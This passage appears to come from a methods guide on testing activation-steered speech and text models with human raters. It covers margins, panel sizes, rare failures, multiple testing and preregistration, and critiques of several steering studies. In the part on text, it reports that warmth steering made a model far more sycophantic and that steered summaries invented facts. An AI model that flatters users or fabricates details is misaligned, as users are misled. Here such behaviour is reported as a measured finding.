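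A voice can also pass despite a measurable loss. DTU's *sensR part2*, a set of worked examples from the Technical University of Denmark, shows this with triangle tests, in which people pick the odd one out of three samples and guessers are right a third of the time. With 80 right answers out of 200, the test shows that people notice a difference, but in fewer than 25% of trials. With 40 out of 100, the same rate, the result is inconclusive, because the data show neither that people notice a difference nor that they notice it in fewer than 20% of trials.

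The number of listeners needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.84)²·σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the listeners' paired differences, meaning each person's average rating of the unsteered voice minus their average rating of the steered one. With σ at 0.5, a margin of 0.3 needs about 18 listeners. A margin of 0.1 needs about 155, because a margin one third as large takes nine times as many people.

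These numbers assume that steering does no damage. If the true loss is 0.12, only 0.18 points of the 0.3 margin are left. Replacing Δ with 0.18 gives 48 listeners, which is why the invented panel has that size. Christensen gives a similar warning for tests with right and wrong answers. If people never hear a difference, a test with 100 trials and a 50% chance level has a 96% probability of showing that they hear one in fewer than a third of trials. If they hear it in a fifth of trials, the probability drops to 38%.

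The formula also ignores the variation between sentences. With only 20 sentences, the panel of 48 has a 57% chance of passing strength 2, not 80%. Giving each listener 20 sentences from a pool of 80 would raise this to about 73% without adding any ratings.

The value of σ usually comes from a pilot and may be far off. If a pilot with ten listeners gives an estimate of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91. If it is 0.7, the study needs 34 listeners instead of 18. It is safer to plan for a value somewhat above the pilot's.

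### Justifying the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result. With a margin of 0.5, strength 2 would pass easily, and with a margin of 0.2 it would fail. *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, therefore says researchers should set the margin independently of the data. It also suggests weighing the loss against the benefit. A helpline might accept slightly less natural speech if the calmer voice reassures distressed callers, but not if the calm is only a matter of taste.

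Medicine has a way to find the smallest loss that matters. Patients with back pain often mark its intensity on a line 100 millimetres long. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to interpreting studies that find no effect, patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at a change of 9 millimetres. Callers in a pilot could similarly compare pairs of clips, to find the difference in ratings at which they start to say "slightly worse". The margin should be smaller than that difference.

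A margin taken from another study is risky because, as Cooper and Yamagishi found, scores depend on the other clips in the session. The developer can instead include a fault that callers already accept, such as the sound of the helpline's old telephone codec, in the same session. The plan could then require steering to do less than half as much damage as the codec. This rule stays the same even if the margin in points changes with how listeners use the scale. The analysis has to allow for uncertainty in both the loss from steering and the loss from the codec.

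Another method bases the margin on the effect size an earlier study could have detected. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which repeated a brain-stimulation experiment, used the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This is a fair way to check an earlier claim, but it doesn't measure what callers mind.

Each new version should always be compared with the original unsteered voice. If it only has to score within 0.3 points of the previous version, four updates could lower the score by more than a full point even though every version passed.

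### Rare but severe failures

The average loss can be small even when a few clips are terrible. Suppose 3% of the calm clips break down completely and score 1, while the rest stay at 4.3. The average falls by only 0.03 × 3.3, or about 0.10 points, which is well within the margin, but a helpline that plays 10,000 clips a day would play 300 broken ones.

The listening test might not contain any broken clips at all. It has only 20 clips at each strength, and with a failure rate of 3% there is a 54% chance that all 20 are fine. The 960 comparisons don't help, since they cover the same 20 clips. If n independent clips contain no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

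1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clips this is 14%. For a larger number of clips, n, it is about 3/n, so the developer needs about 300 flawless clips to claim a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. Software can check thousands of clips for silence, missing words and endless speech. For failures that only people can hear, one listener per clip is enough to flag suspicious cases for others to check, so 300 clips need far fewer ratings than the main test.

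Even without outright failures, a system's effect can vary greatly from sentence to sentence. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026) used triangle tests to compare four speech-denoising programs with each other and with clean recordings. The 92 listeners found the odd one out in 70% of trials, or 55% after correction for guessing. For individual sentences, the uncorrected figure ranged from 34%, about chance level, to 100%. Each sentence had about 56 answers, so luck alone can't explain such a wide range, but some of it may arise because different sentences tested different pairs of programs.

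A steering study should publish the loss for every sentence and the share of clips that score below 2. The worst sentence in a small test usually looks worse than it is, because its low ratings are partly due to chance. To estimate its actual loss, the developer can generate new clips of that sentence and have new listeners rate them.

### Testing many attributes

The developer may also measure intelligibility, hoarseness, rhythm, listening effort and similarity to the original speaker. With naturalness, that makes six attributes at four strengths, or 24 tests. If steering did no harm and the tests were independent, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one showed significant damage.

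The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes a false alarm unlikely but real differences harder to find, as *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* warns. A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* did this within each group of related tests.

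The usual way to control the false discovery rate is to sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a threshold that rises with its rank. For example, four tests might give p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three results count as differences. The Bonferroni correction would use 0.0125 for all four tests and count only the first.

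Either correction can favour the developer in a search for damage, because it makes harm harder to report. Researchers should also publish the uncorrected results, and treat any sign of harm in them as a reason to test further.

Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the voice has to pass on all six attributes, since extra tests only make it harder to pass. But requiring all six reduces power. If the voice has an 80% chance of passing on each attribute, and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing on all six. The developer should either recruit more listeners or limit the list to attributes that matter.

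Testing four strengths gives a bad voice four chances to pass. The developer can test strength 1 first and go on to the next strength only after a pass. The risk of approving a strength that does too much damage then stays at 5%.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Many of these decisions, including the margin, the model and the list of attributes, can change the result. Researchers can preregister the study by filing a dated plan with a public registry before they collect any data. Readers can then check whether a developer who reports a margin of 0.3 chose it before seeing a loss of 0.25.

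The plan should also specify when recruitment will stop. Someone who checks for a significant difference after every 20 listeners, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of a false positive by the fifth check, rather than 5%. A developer who keeps recruiting until the voice passes a non-inferiority test similarly raises the risk of wrongly passing it. Repeated checks are acceptable if the plan includes them and uses a stricter threshold for each.

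The developer can still run analyses that were not preregistered. If listeners comment that the calm voice sounds drugged, the developer should report this, label it as an unplanned finding and test it on new clips.

### What a report must state

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* lists the minimum for any listening test, namely the numbers of listeners, clips and ratings, the question, the scale and the statistical test. Steering studies need more detail:

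- **Steering:** the model, the examples used to build the vector, the layers steered, any rescaling, every strength tested and how the developer chose them.
- **Comparisons:** the unsteered baseline and any prompted version, random vector, reference or anchor.
- **Clips:** the number of sentences, voices and seeds, how the developer selected them, any loudness adjustment, and every clip left out, with the reason.
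- **Listeners:** how many took part, how the developer recruited, screened and trained them, their language and equipment, and the results with and without excluded people.
- **Task:** the exact instructions and question, the scale and its steps, the order of clips, and the number of ratings per clip and per listener.
- **Target effect:** its size at each strength, as judged by people.
- **Damage:** the average loss at each strength with its interval, for each attribute measured, and the loss for each sentence.
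- **Detection:** the number of trials and right answers for each listener, and the formula behind any d′.
- **Analysis:** the model with all its random effects, and any correction for multiple tests.
- **Claims of no damage:** the margin, the reason for it, the date it was fixed and the calculation behind the number of listeners.
- **Failures:** the number of broken clips out of all clips generated, with an upper limit for the true rate.
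- **Plan and data:** a link to the preregistration, a list of departures from it, and the clips and individual ratings.

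## Testing steered text with human readers

Listeners can switch between two voices in the middle of a word, but readers need about half a minute for each 120-word passage and remember only the gist of the first by the time they finish the second. Most of the earlier methods still work for text with some changes. An ordinary ABX test, for example, is pointless because readers can match X to A or B by checking the words.

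Memory also distorts the comparison, because a reader who has seen a clear version of a story can work out what a garbled version was meant to say. Listeners could do the same with damaged telephone speech after hearing a clean copy. Length and topic also affect ratings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when it steered strongly towards compassion. Readers may rate such an answer lower because they are tired of reading. Someone who dislikes an essay's view of government may also call the essay unclear, which is another example of the halo effect.

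The hardest problem is that readers can miss a mistake in fluent text, just as listeners can miss a wrong platform number in a clear announcement.

### Adapting the procedures

Passages should be short, perhaps 100 to 150 words, and all versions should answer the same prompt. The tester can cut longer answers at the last full sentence before the limit, but should report their full length separately, since wordiness may itself be damage from steering.

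Readers also need to see an excerpt from near the end of long answers and conversations, because damage can build up. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered a chatbot through 20-turn conversations and had a language model grade the replies. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% in the first turns to 13% in the last, as the chatbot got stuck repeating itself. With a written instruction instead of steering, the share stayed at 100%.

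Showing two versions side by side is the closest equivalent to switching between clips, because readers can look back and forth. This format suits small differences in tone or clarity. The steered version should appear on the left for half of the readers. A test of whether a text is understandable on its own should show each reader only one version.

Rotating the versions across groups of readers lets every reader rate every version without seeing the same prompt twice. Suppose there are 40 prompts and four versions: unsteered, weakly steered, strongly steered and prompted. The first group gets prompts 1 to 10 unsteered, 11 to 20 weakly steered, 21 to 30 strongly steered and 31 to 40 prompted. Each later group gets the same prompts with the versions shifted one place further. Each reader then rates ten passages of each version, and with 40 readers, ten per group, each passage gets ten ratings.

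A test of quality needs several questions, because a single score doesn't show which fault lowered it. The model judge that Heyman and Vandeputte used gives one score from 0 to 100 for how coherent an answer is "in the context of the question". A person scoring the same way could take off points because the text contradicts itself or goes off topic. Steering can cause either fault, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports that steered models often dropped the user's topic and turned entirely to the steered behaviour. The examples below are invented answers to a customer who asks when a shop closes on Sunday.

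| Attribute | What the reader sees | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The answer alone | "The shop it closes closes at at nine." |
| Coherence | The answer alone | "We close at nine. Come any time before midnight." |
| Relevance | The answer and the request | "Our shop opened in 1962 and has always been family-run." |
| Tone | The answer and a list of tones | "Nine. As the sign says." |
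| Accuracy | The answer and the correct facts | "We close at eight on Sundays." |

A reader who knows the request may judge the writing by how well it answers, so Xenos and colleagues first showed readers the answer alone and asked about fluency. They then revealed the request and asked about relevance, and only after that named the concept that the steering was supposed to add. Readers couldn't go back to change a rating, and nobody saw two answers to the same request. The researchers told them to ignore lists, headings and abrupt endings. Before the test, readers had to rate two easy examples correctly. One repeated the same sentence three times, and readers who didn't give it zero for fluency were excluded.

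Ratings don't show where a text fails. A passage that is excellent for 100 words and then loops may get the same score as one that is slightly awkward throughout. Readers can instead be asked to click on the first sentence that seems wrong, or on a "nowhere" button if none does. If seven of ten readers click on the fifth sentence, the text probably went wrong there. If their clicks are scattered, they may be reacting to the general style or finding faults because they were asked to look for them. Clicks on unsteered passages show how often readers do this without any steering.

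### Six emotions at eight strengths

Diallo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published their test of emotional steering in January 2026. They gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 19 different prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents" and "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". For each prompt, the model wrote one text for every combination of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) and eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35.

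The researchers recruited 227 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 190, ten for each prompt. They excluded people who finished suspiciously fast or failed a test of recognising emotions in text. Each reader rated all 48 texts for a single prompt, in random order. Readers used sliders from 0 to 7 to rate how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was.

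The table gives the average ratings for three of the emotions. "Emotion" is the rating of the emotion that the steering was aiming for.

| Strength | Anger: emotion | Anger: comprehensibility | Disgust: emotion | Disgust: comprehensibility | Fear: emotion | Fear: comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
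| 0.20 | 2.34 | 5.58 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Comprehensibility fell by 0.25 points or less up to a steering strength of about 0.15, but the emotions were still faint at that strength, at around 2 points out of 7. At higher strengths, the loss of comprehensibility varied by emotion. At 0.25, fear reached 4.03 and comprehensibility fell by 0.57 points, while disgust reached 4.54 and comprehensibility fell by 1.17. Raising the strength to 0.35 added only 0.32 points of disgust and lowered comprehensibility by another 1.89 points. Surprise was the worst case, since the texts became much harder to follow without ever seeming more surprised. Joy and sadness did little harm to comprehensibility even at the highest strength.

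Diallo and colleagues measured the overall effect of strength with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to strength divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.488 for comprehensibility, so strength accounted for about as much of the variation in readers' responses as was left unexplained. This effect is large, but its size depends on the range of strengths tested, and it would have been much smaller if the study had stopped at 0.15.

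The design has two weaknesses. First, it used only one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength, so each average in the table is based on only 19 texts, however many people read them. Second, readers saw 48 answers to the same prompt. By the fortieth, they knew roughly what to expect, which may have made the damaged texts easier to understand. They were probably also tired, since sessions averaged 65 minutes.

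### Anger that reads as disgust

The most useful result for finding collateral damage is that steering towards one emotion also raised the ratings of others. As the strength increased from 0 to 0.35, steering towards anger raised the anger rating by 2.19 points, the disgust rating by almost as much (1.98), and the sadness rating by about half a point. Steering towards disgust likewise raised the anger rating from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30, and texts steered towards fear also seemed sadder.

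The automatic emotion classifier made steering look more selective than the human ratings did. As the steering strength rose, its scores for the other emotions mostly stayed level or fell. This is partly because the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so a higher score for one lowers the combined score of the rest. Human readers used a separate slider for each of the six emotions, so they could rate a text high on both anger and disgust.

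Anger was an exception. Readers found both anger and disgust in the texts steered toward anger, with anger slightly ahead. The classifier's anger score for the same texts never got much above 0.2, while its disgust score rose to slightly over 0.5. A developer with only the classifier's scores would conclude that the vector had produced disgust instead of anger.

It is less clear whether the extra disgust is damage. Angry people often express disgust, and readers might find as much of it in an angry letter written by a person. The study did not compare the steered texts with such letters, or with texts from a model that was prompted, rather than steered, to write angrily.

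### Can the scores stand in for readers?

Diallo and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.776 between readers' ratings of the target emotion and the classifier's scores for that emotion. The correlation is 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise. In their abstract, they describe this as strong agreement between human and automatic "quality ratings" and conclude that automatic scoring can stand in for perceived quality, but the correlation doesn't involve ratings of quality.

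Each of these values also comes from just eight pairs of averages, one per steering strength. Any two quantities that both rise with strength will correlate highly in such a comparison, even if they have little else in common. Steering strength alone, with no information about the text, matches the readers' published averages slightly better than the classifier does, with a mean correlation of 0.94 over these five emotions compared with 0.90. The individual correlations for strength are 0.97 for disgust, 0.97 for fear, 0.98 for sadness, 0.96 for anger and 0.80 for joy.

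A fairer test would hold the steering strength constant. For example, one could use the existing data to check whether, among the 19 texts steered towards anger at strength 0.20, the classifier gives its highest scores to the ones that readers found angriest.

The automatic quality score was a comprehensibility grade from 1 to 10, given by the same language model that had written the texts. The average grade began to fall at about the same steering strengths as the readers' ratings, which suggests the grades could help find the strength at which text starts to break down. However, the paper does not report how strongly the grades and ratings correlate, and it gives no evidence that the model can identify the individual texts that readers struggle with.

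The model and the readers also received different instructions. The model's instructions defined comprehensibility as clarity and logical coherence, while readers were only told to select "the comprehensibility you would assign" to the text. Diallo and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have judged the grammar and others the difficulty of the ideas. Such a vague question also makes dumping more likely, because readers who found a text irrelevant or unpleasant could only record that in their comprehensibility rating.

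It is also unclear how far readers agreed about comprehensibility, the one scale that measured damage, because the intraclass correlations cover only the emotions. For a single reader, they range from 0.05 for surprise to 0.43 for disgust. For the average of ten readers, they range from 0.28 to 0.87, though the abstract leaves out surprise and gives 0.71 to 0.87. Agreement on surprise is probably low because steering hardly changed how much surprise readers perceived in the texts.

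The study did include a way to check how much noise a single rating contains. At a strength of zero, the text is the same whichever emotion the steering targets, so each reader rated one unsteered text six times, as hidden repeats. The spread of each person's six ratings would show the noise, unless readers recognised the text. For example, someone who gave 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 and 6 would have a standard deviation of 0.63. The average ratings for the copies are close, at 5.91, 5.83 and 5.79 for three of them, but averages over 190 people would be close even if individuals answered erratically. The paper doesn't report the spread within each person's ratings, though calculating it would need no new data.

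### Summaries that invent facts

Summaries are a good test of steering because they can be checked against a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 language models as they summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty. The researchers evaluated the results with automatic measures, which they checked against grades from another language model, GPT-5-mini, but no people rated the summaries.

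They describe two stages of damage as steering strength rises. The model first invents facts that fit the steering, such as good news in a summary steered to be positive. At higher strengths, it starts to repeat words associated with the target. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before their text degraded. Prompting barely reduced quality, though in small models it also had less effect than steering.

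One of their examples is a news article about the airline Finnair after the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. In the unsteered summary, criticism on social media forces Finnair to backtrack on its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, a small Llama model wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers" and replaced Malaysia Airlines with Singapore Airlines. A careful reader might notice that this summary contradicts itself about whether Finnair flew over Ukraine, but only someone who knew the story would know that the praise and the airline name are wrong.

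Steering changed the output of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, more subtly. The model summarised a chat in which a man called John asks about homework and complains about his job. With negative steering, the summary also says that John "doubts his ability to manage the workload" and feels isolated. Neither detail is in the unsteered summary. The sentences are fluent, and a reader needs the original chat to tell whether John said either thing.

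The order of the two stages seems to depend on the vector, so a tester who wants to know the order has to check each one. Braun and colleagues found that steering sentiment produced more invented facts than steering reading difficulty. In GPT-5-mini's grades, which appear to come from summaries steered for reading difficulty, fluency failed first. At a strength of 1.5, fluency had dropped from 0.98 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while faithfulness to the source had dropped only from 0.93 to 0.84.

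Braun and colleagues warn that their measures can't fully capture human preferences, particularly when the invented facts are subtle. A test with people could use two groups. One would read only the summaries and rate their clarity. The other would compare each summary with its source and mark every unsupported statement. Both groups would also need to judge unsteered summaries, because those contain mistakes too. If steering left the clarity rating at 6 out of 7 but raised the number of unsupported statements from 0.2 to 1.1 per summary, the first group would have missed the damage.

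### Other tests with readers

Diallo and colleagues present their work as the first human evaluation of activation steering, but at least two earlier papers had tested steered text on people. One was *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), in which 14 people talked to chatbots steered towards their preferences. Steering strength correlated at 0.37 with how strongly the conversations expressed those preferences, which is a measure of control rather than damage.

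In a more relevant test by Xenos and colleagues, 23 people rated 296 answers on a scale with only three points, from 0 to 2. Some answers were unsteered, and the rest were steered by one of four methods, including a new one designed to remove unrelated features, such as topic and style, from the steering vector. On a score that combined fluency, relevance and the presence of the target concept, people ranked the methods in the same order as the language model judge.

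For individual answers, the judge was a poor guide to damage. Its scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.55 for relevance and for the target concept, but only 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the answers full marks for fluency, while the judge gave 59% of them the middle mark. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the clustering of human ratings at the top of the scale, which is plausible. Also, 202 of the answers had only one human rater each, so one person's lapse could change an answer's score. Even so, the result gives no reason to trust the judge to identify badly written answers.

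The crowding of ratings at the top of the scale also inflates the agreement between raters. People who rated the same answer gave it identical fluency marks 71% of the time, but two people who each gave full marks to a random 77% of the answers would agree at least 62% of the time. A finer scale or paired comparisons would have separated the better answers from each other.

Xenos and colleagues write that their method has "no severe quality cost". Its answers compared well with those of the other steering methods but did worse against unsteered answers. People rated the steered answer less fluent on 33% of the requests and less relevant on 41%. At least 35% of the comparisons were ties, so steering can have improved relevance on no more than 24%. Some loss of relevance is to be expected, because the aim is to work fishing or dog training into answers about something else.

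The largest test is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be warm and personal or, with negative strengths, cold and formal. In a preregistered pilot, 297 people read three conversations, held one of their own and rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers measured coherence by averaging ratings of how coherent, clear and grammatical the text was. This is more precise than asking only how comprehensible it was. Participants also ranked four answers to the same prompt by warmth.

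Warmth rose steadily as steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. This is limited evidence of safety, because strong steering could lower coherence at both ends of the range, and a straight line fitted to that pattern can be flat. The researchers also compared curved models, but a non-inferiority test with a fixed margin would have tested more directly whether coherence was preserved. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell at the two extremes, so the main experiments used strengths between −1 and 1.

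On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a far larger change than any the coherence scales could show. Users did not seem to mind. In the main experiment, about 2,000 people talked to the model every weekday for four weeks and rated the warm and cold versions equally helpful.

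Participants found the warm versions more engaging, but the advantage fell from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. A test in which each person reads a steered text once would have recorded only the initial 11-point advantage.

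## Listening tests of steered speech and music

In several studies, researchers have asked listeners to judge steered voices, but usually at only one moderate steering strength. Researchers who compared several strengths mostly asked how emotional the voice sounded, not whether it sounded worse.

### Naturalness at a single strength

Xie and colleagues had three speech models imitate the voices in 100 neutral recordings, half English and half Chinese, while steering them towards an emotion at a strength of 2. An unstated number of raters then scored naturalness from 1 to 5. Steered CosyVoice2 averaged 3.65, slightly below EmoVoice's 3.81. EmoVoice is a system that takes a written description of the emotion.

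That comparison is weak evidence about damage, because the rival systems were scored on their developers' demonstration samples. Xie and colleagues used these samples because they couldn't guarantee that their own runs of the rivals would work as well. When they did run the rivals on their own test sentences, EmoVoice's word error rate was 5.3%, compared with 2.9% on its demonstration samples, and EmoDubber's was 65.9%, compared with 18.6%. Faulty reproduction may explain part of these gaps, but if the developers picked their best clips, the scores understate how well the steered voice did against its rivals.

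The same model without steering is a better comparison. The results table includes unsteered versions of F5-TTS and E2-TTS, but lists CosyVoice2 only in the version that follows written descriptions of emotion. Automatic scores for the other two models suggest small losses. In F5-TTS, steering raised the word error rate from 2.1% to 2.8% and lowered speaker similarity from 0.66 to 0.64. In E2-TTS, it raised the word error rate from 2.7% to 3.3% and lowered speaker similarity from 0.64 to 0.59.

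Raters had to ignore how emotional a clip was and whether its words were correct. Ignoring the emotion is a sensible precaution against the halo effect. However, the scale has no obvious score for a voice that sounds human but slurs its words. A 3 means "noticeable synthetic artifacts, but intelligible", a 2 means intelligible but clearly robotic, and a 1 means heavily distorted or unnatural. A separate test, in which steering removed an emotion from the voice, has the same problem. The top mark required speech that was both neutral and natural, while the lower marks described only how much emotion was left, so a robotic voice without any emotion fitted none of them.

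Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, used training to find the steering direction instead of taking a difference of means. For each emotion, training produces a table of numbers W that turns the current activation h into a steering vector, and the program then computes

h' = h + α·ε·hW

where ε is fixed at 0.001 and α is 1 by default. Ten listeners rated 25 clips from each of three systems on scales from 1 to 5:

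| System | Quality and naturalness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, prompted with an emotion | 4.07 ± 0.10 | 3.67 ± 0.14 |
| The same, fully retrained on emotional speech | 3.93 ± 0.13 | 3.79 ± 0.14 |
| CosyVoice, prompted and steered | 4.14 ± 0.09 | 3.96 ± 0.12 |

The steered voice sounded more emotional and no less natural. In the test by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, adding steering to written instructions lowered the naturalness of a later CosyVoice model by up to 1.70 points. Training may explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues trained W to reproduce recordings of real emotional speech, which discourages edits that make the speech unlike a recording. Nothing in the calculation of a difference of means discourages such edits.

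However, the ratings don't rule out a modest loss of naturalness. Each system received 250 ratings from only ten people, yet the published intervals are about as wide as one would expect from 250 independent ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8. In the helpline example, allowing for repeated listeners and sentences made the margin of error almost three times as wide. If the same applies here, the steered voice could be up to about 0.27 points less natural than the prompted one, even though its average was 0.07 points higher.

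### A quality vote that may follow the emotion vote

Zhou and colleagues also ran a paired test, again with ten listeners. The steered version received 72% of the votes for quality and 81% for emotion. When they added steering to the retrained model, the results were almost the same, at 72% and 80%.

The 72% is surprisingly high, given that the steered voice led by only 0.07 points in the ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, a steered clip with that lead would get the higher of two separate ratings only about 52% of the time. Direct comparison is more sensitive, which could explain some of the gap. Listeners may also have chosen the clip they found more expressive when asked about quality.

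The paper doesn't report whether listeners cast the two votes separately, or how often the votes agreed. Suppose the two versions were equally good, and listeners repeated their emotion vote as their quality vote in seven pairs out of ten and guessed in the rest. The steered version would then win 0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 72% of the quality votes. The published result is therefore consistent with either a real improvement in quality or no difference.

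Zhou and colleagues could use their existing data to help separate these explanations. They could count how often the steered clip still won on quality when a listener found the unsteered clip more emotional. If it won about half of those votes or more, the preference for its quality didn't depend on the emotion. A new test could ask different listeners about emotion and quality.

### Stronger steering, judged only by its emotion

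Both teams also had people listen to clips steered at several strengths. Xie and colleagues played series of clips in which the emotion grew gradually stronger, and steered F5-TTS scored 4.00 out of 5. But the raters had to judge how smoothly the emotion changed and ignore how natural each clip sounded, so a series could get full marks even if each clip sounded slightly more robotic than the last. The strengths stopped at 2, and the speech could become unintelligible at 3, so the test doesn't show where between the two the damage begins.

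Zhou and colleagues made five versions of each test sentence, with steering strengths from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Listeners compared neighbouring versions and picked the one with the stronger emotional expression. The more strongly steered clip won 68% of the votes for surprise, 64% for anger, 61% for sadness, 56% for neutral speech and 49% for happiness. With five sentences, four pairs per sentence and ten listeners, there were about 200 votes for each emotion, so the results for neutral speech and happiness are hard to distinguish from chance. The neutral result is also hard to interpret, because if steering made a voice more neutral, the more strongly steered clip should have lost.

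The paper concludes that a moderate increase in strength has "minimal impact on speech quality", but its evidence comes from automatic measures, as no listener in this test answered a question about quality. As the strength rose from 1 to 3, a predicted quality score fell only from 3.19 to 3.13, but the word error rate rose from 7.9% to 11.6%. At a strength of 4, an emotion classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply, to below its level without steering. The strength of 3, which the paper calls "best", produced the emotions that the classifier recognised most accurately, but it garbled more words than the default.

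### When a question becomes a statement

In English, the pitch on the last word usually distinguishes "It's Marilyn." from "It's Marilyn?" In *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) tried to turn one into the other in two speech models, CSM and Fish Audio S2. Each model has a large network that works through the sentence one short frame at a time and a small network that fills in each frame's acoustic detail. Vigneaux and Cole steered the large network's activation during the final word.

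In their first experiment, they took a finished recording, edited the activation and reran only the small network. They measured harmonicity, the strength of the voice's regular vibration relative to noise, in decibels. It falls when a voice becomes hoarse or breathy. The table compares the edited words with words processed the same way but without the edit, and with the model's own sentences of the intended type.

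| Final word | CSM (dB) | S2 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Question, no edit | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Question steered towards a statement | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| The model's own statements | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Statement, no edit | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| Statement steered towards a question | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| The model's own questions | 17.7 | 17.8 |

Steering towards a statement made the voice much rougher, while steering in the opposite direction did not. In CSM, the proportion of the word with a measurable pitch also fell from 92% to 72% when steering made a question more like a statement. A study that tested only one direction could therefore miss the damage or exaggerate it.

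A second method did much less harm. Vigneaux and Cole built new vectors from recordings of people imitating rising and falling melodies, and let the whole model generate the final word under steering so that it could adjust the timing and sounds to the new melody. A steering strength of 1 equaled the distance between the average activations for the two melodies. At a strength of 1.5, the steered statements were about 1.5 decibels less harmonic than CSM's own statements and 2 decibels less than S2's, and 56% to 57% of the questions took on a statement's melody. At a strength of 2.5, 80% to 82% did, but harmonicity was 4 to 5 decibels below that of ordinary statements.

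The paper states that nobody listened to these clips in a formal test. At the chosen steering strengths, the naturalness predictor UTMOS scored the steered clips within 0.2 points of the models' ordinary sentences. In CSM, for example, steered statements scored 3.35 and ordinary ones 3.47. These scores are weak evidence that the steered clips sound natural, because such predictors are not very sensitive to melody and emphasis, and each score covers the whole sentence although the steering affected only its last word.

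The two measures also gave conflicting results for strong steering towards a question. Harmonicity kept improving as the pitch rose, even after the voice had become artificially high, but the UTMOS score for CSM's clips was only 2.68 at a strength of 4.5. Listeners would have to judge how much roughness or high pitch matters, especially since people's voices often become creaky at the end of a statement.

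Damaged speech could have been mistaken for successful steering. When the voice broke down so badly that its pitch was hard to measure, a classifier trained on human speech still assigned it a melody. It gave 85% of such words in CSM and 89% in S2 the low melody typical of the models' statements. Vigneaux and Cole therefore counted these words separately, much as Kuli excluded silent clips that a classifier would have called sad.

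They also measured how often the melody changed without steering. When CSM generated the same statements again with new random seeds, 20% of them switched to the question side of the dividing line, compared with 56% when it was steered towards a question.

This experiment would be unusually easy to turn into a good listening test, because the same model can produce the intended melody without steering if the tester types a question mark. Listeners could compare a steered question with an ordinary one in the same voice, and few would mark the steered one down merely for sounding like a question. The match is imperfect, because most steered questions ended on a high, level pitch, while unsteered questions more often kept rising to the end.

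### Accents, laughter and gender

Vigneaux and Cole also cite work that uses steering to neutralise a speaker's accent. Naturalness ratings would be misleading in such a study, because English raters in the experiment described earlier marked accented human speech down by about a point. If steering removed an accent of that strength but damaged the voice enough to otherwise lower the rating by 0.5 points, the rating would still rise by about half a point.

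A tester could apply the same vector to a speaker who doesn't have the accent. That voice has no such accent to remove, so a lower rating would more likely mean damage. Listeners should also check whether the original speaker is still recognisable, since people recognise a voice partly by its accent.

Other work they cite steers laughter, gender and speaking rate with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each target rules out a different automatic check. A speaker similarity score should fall when steering changes the apparent gender, and naturalness predictors may give low scores even to real laughter. Human raters can allow for the intended change, but they may also excuse real faults, for example by mistaking a garbled word for part of a laugh.

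### How much of a song may change

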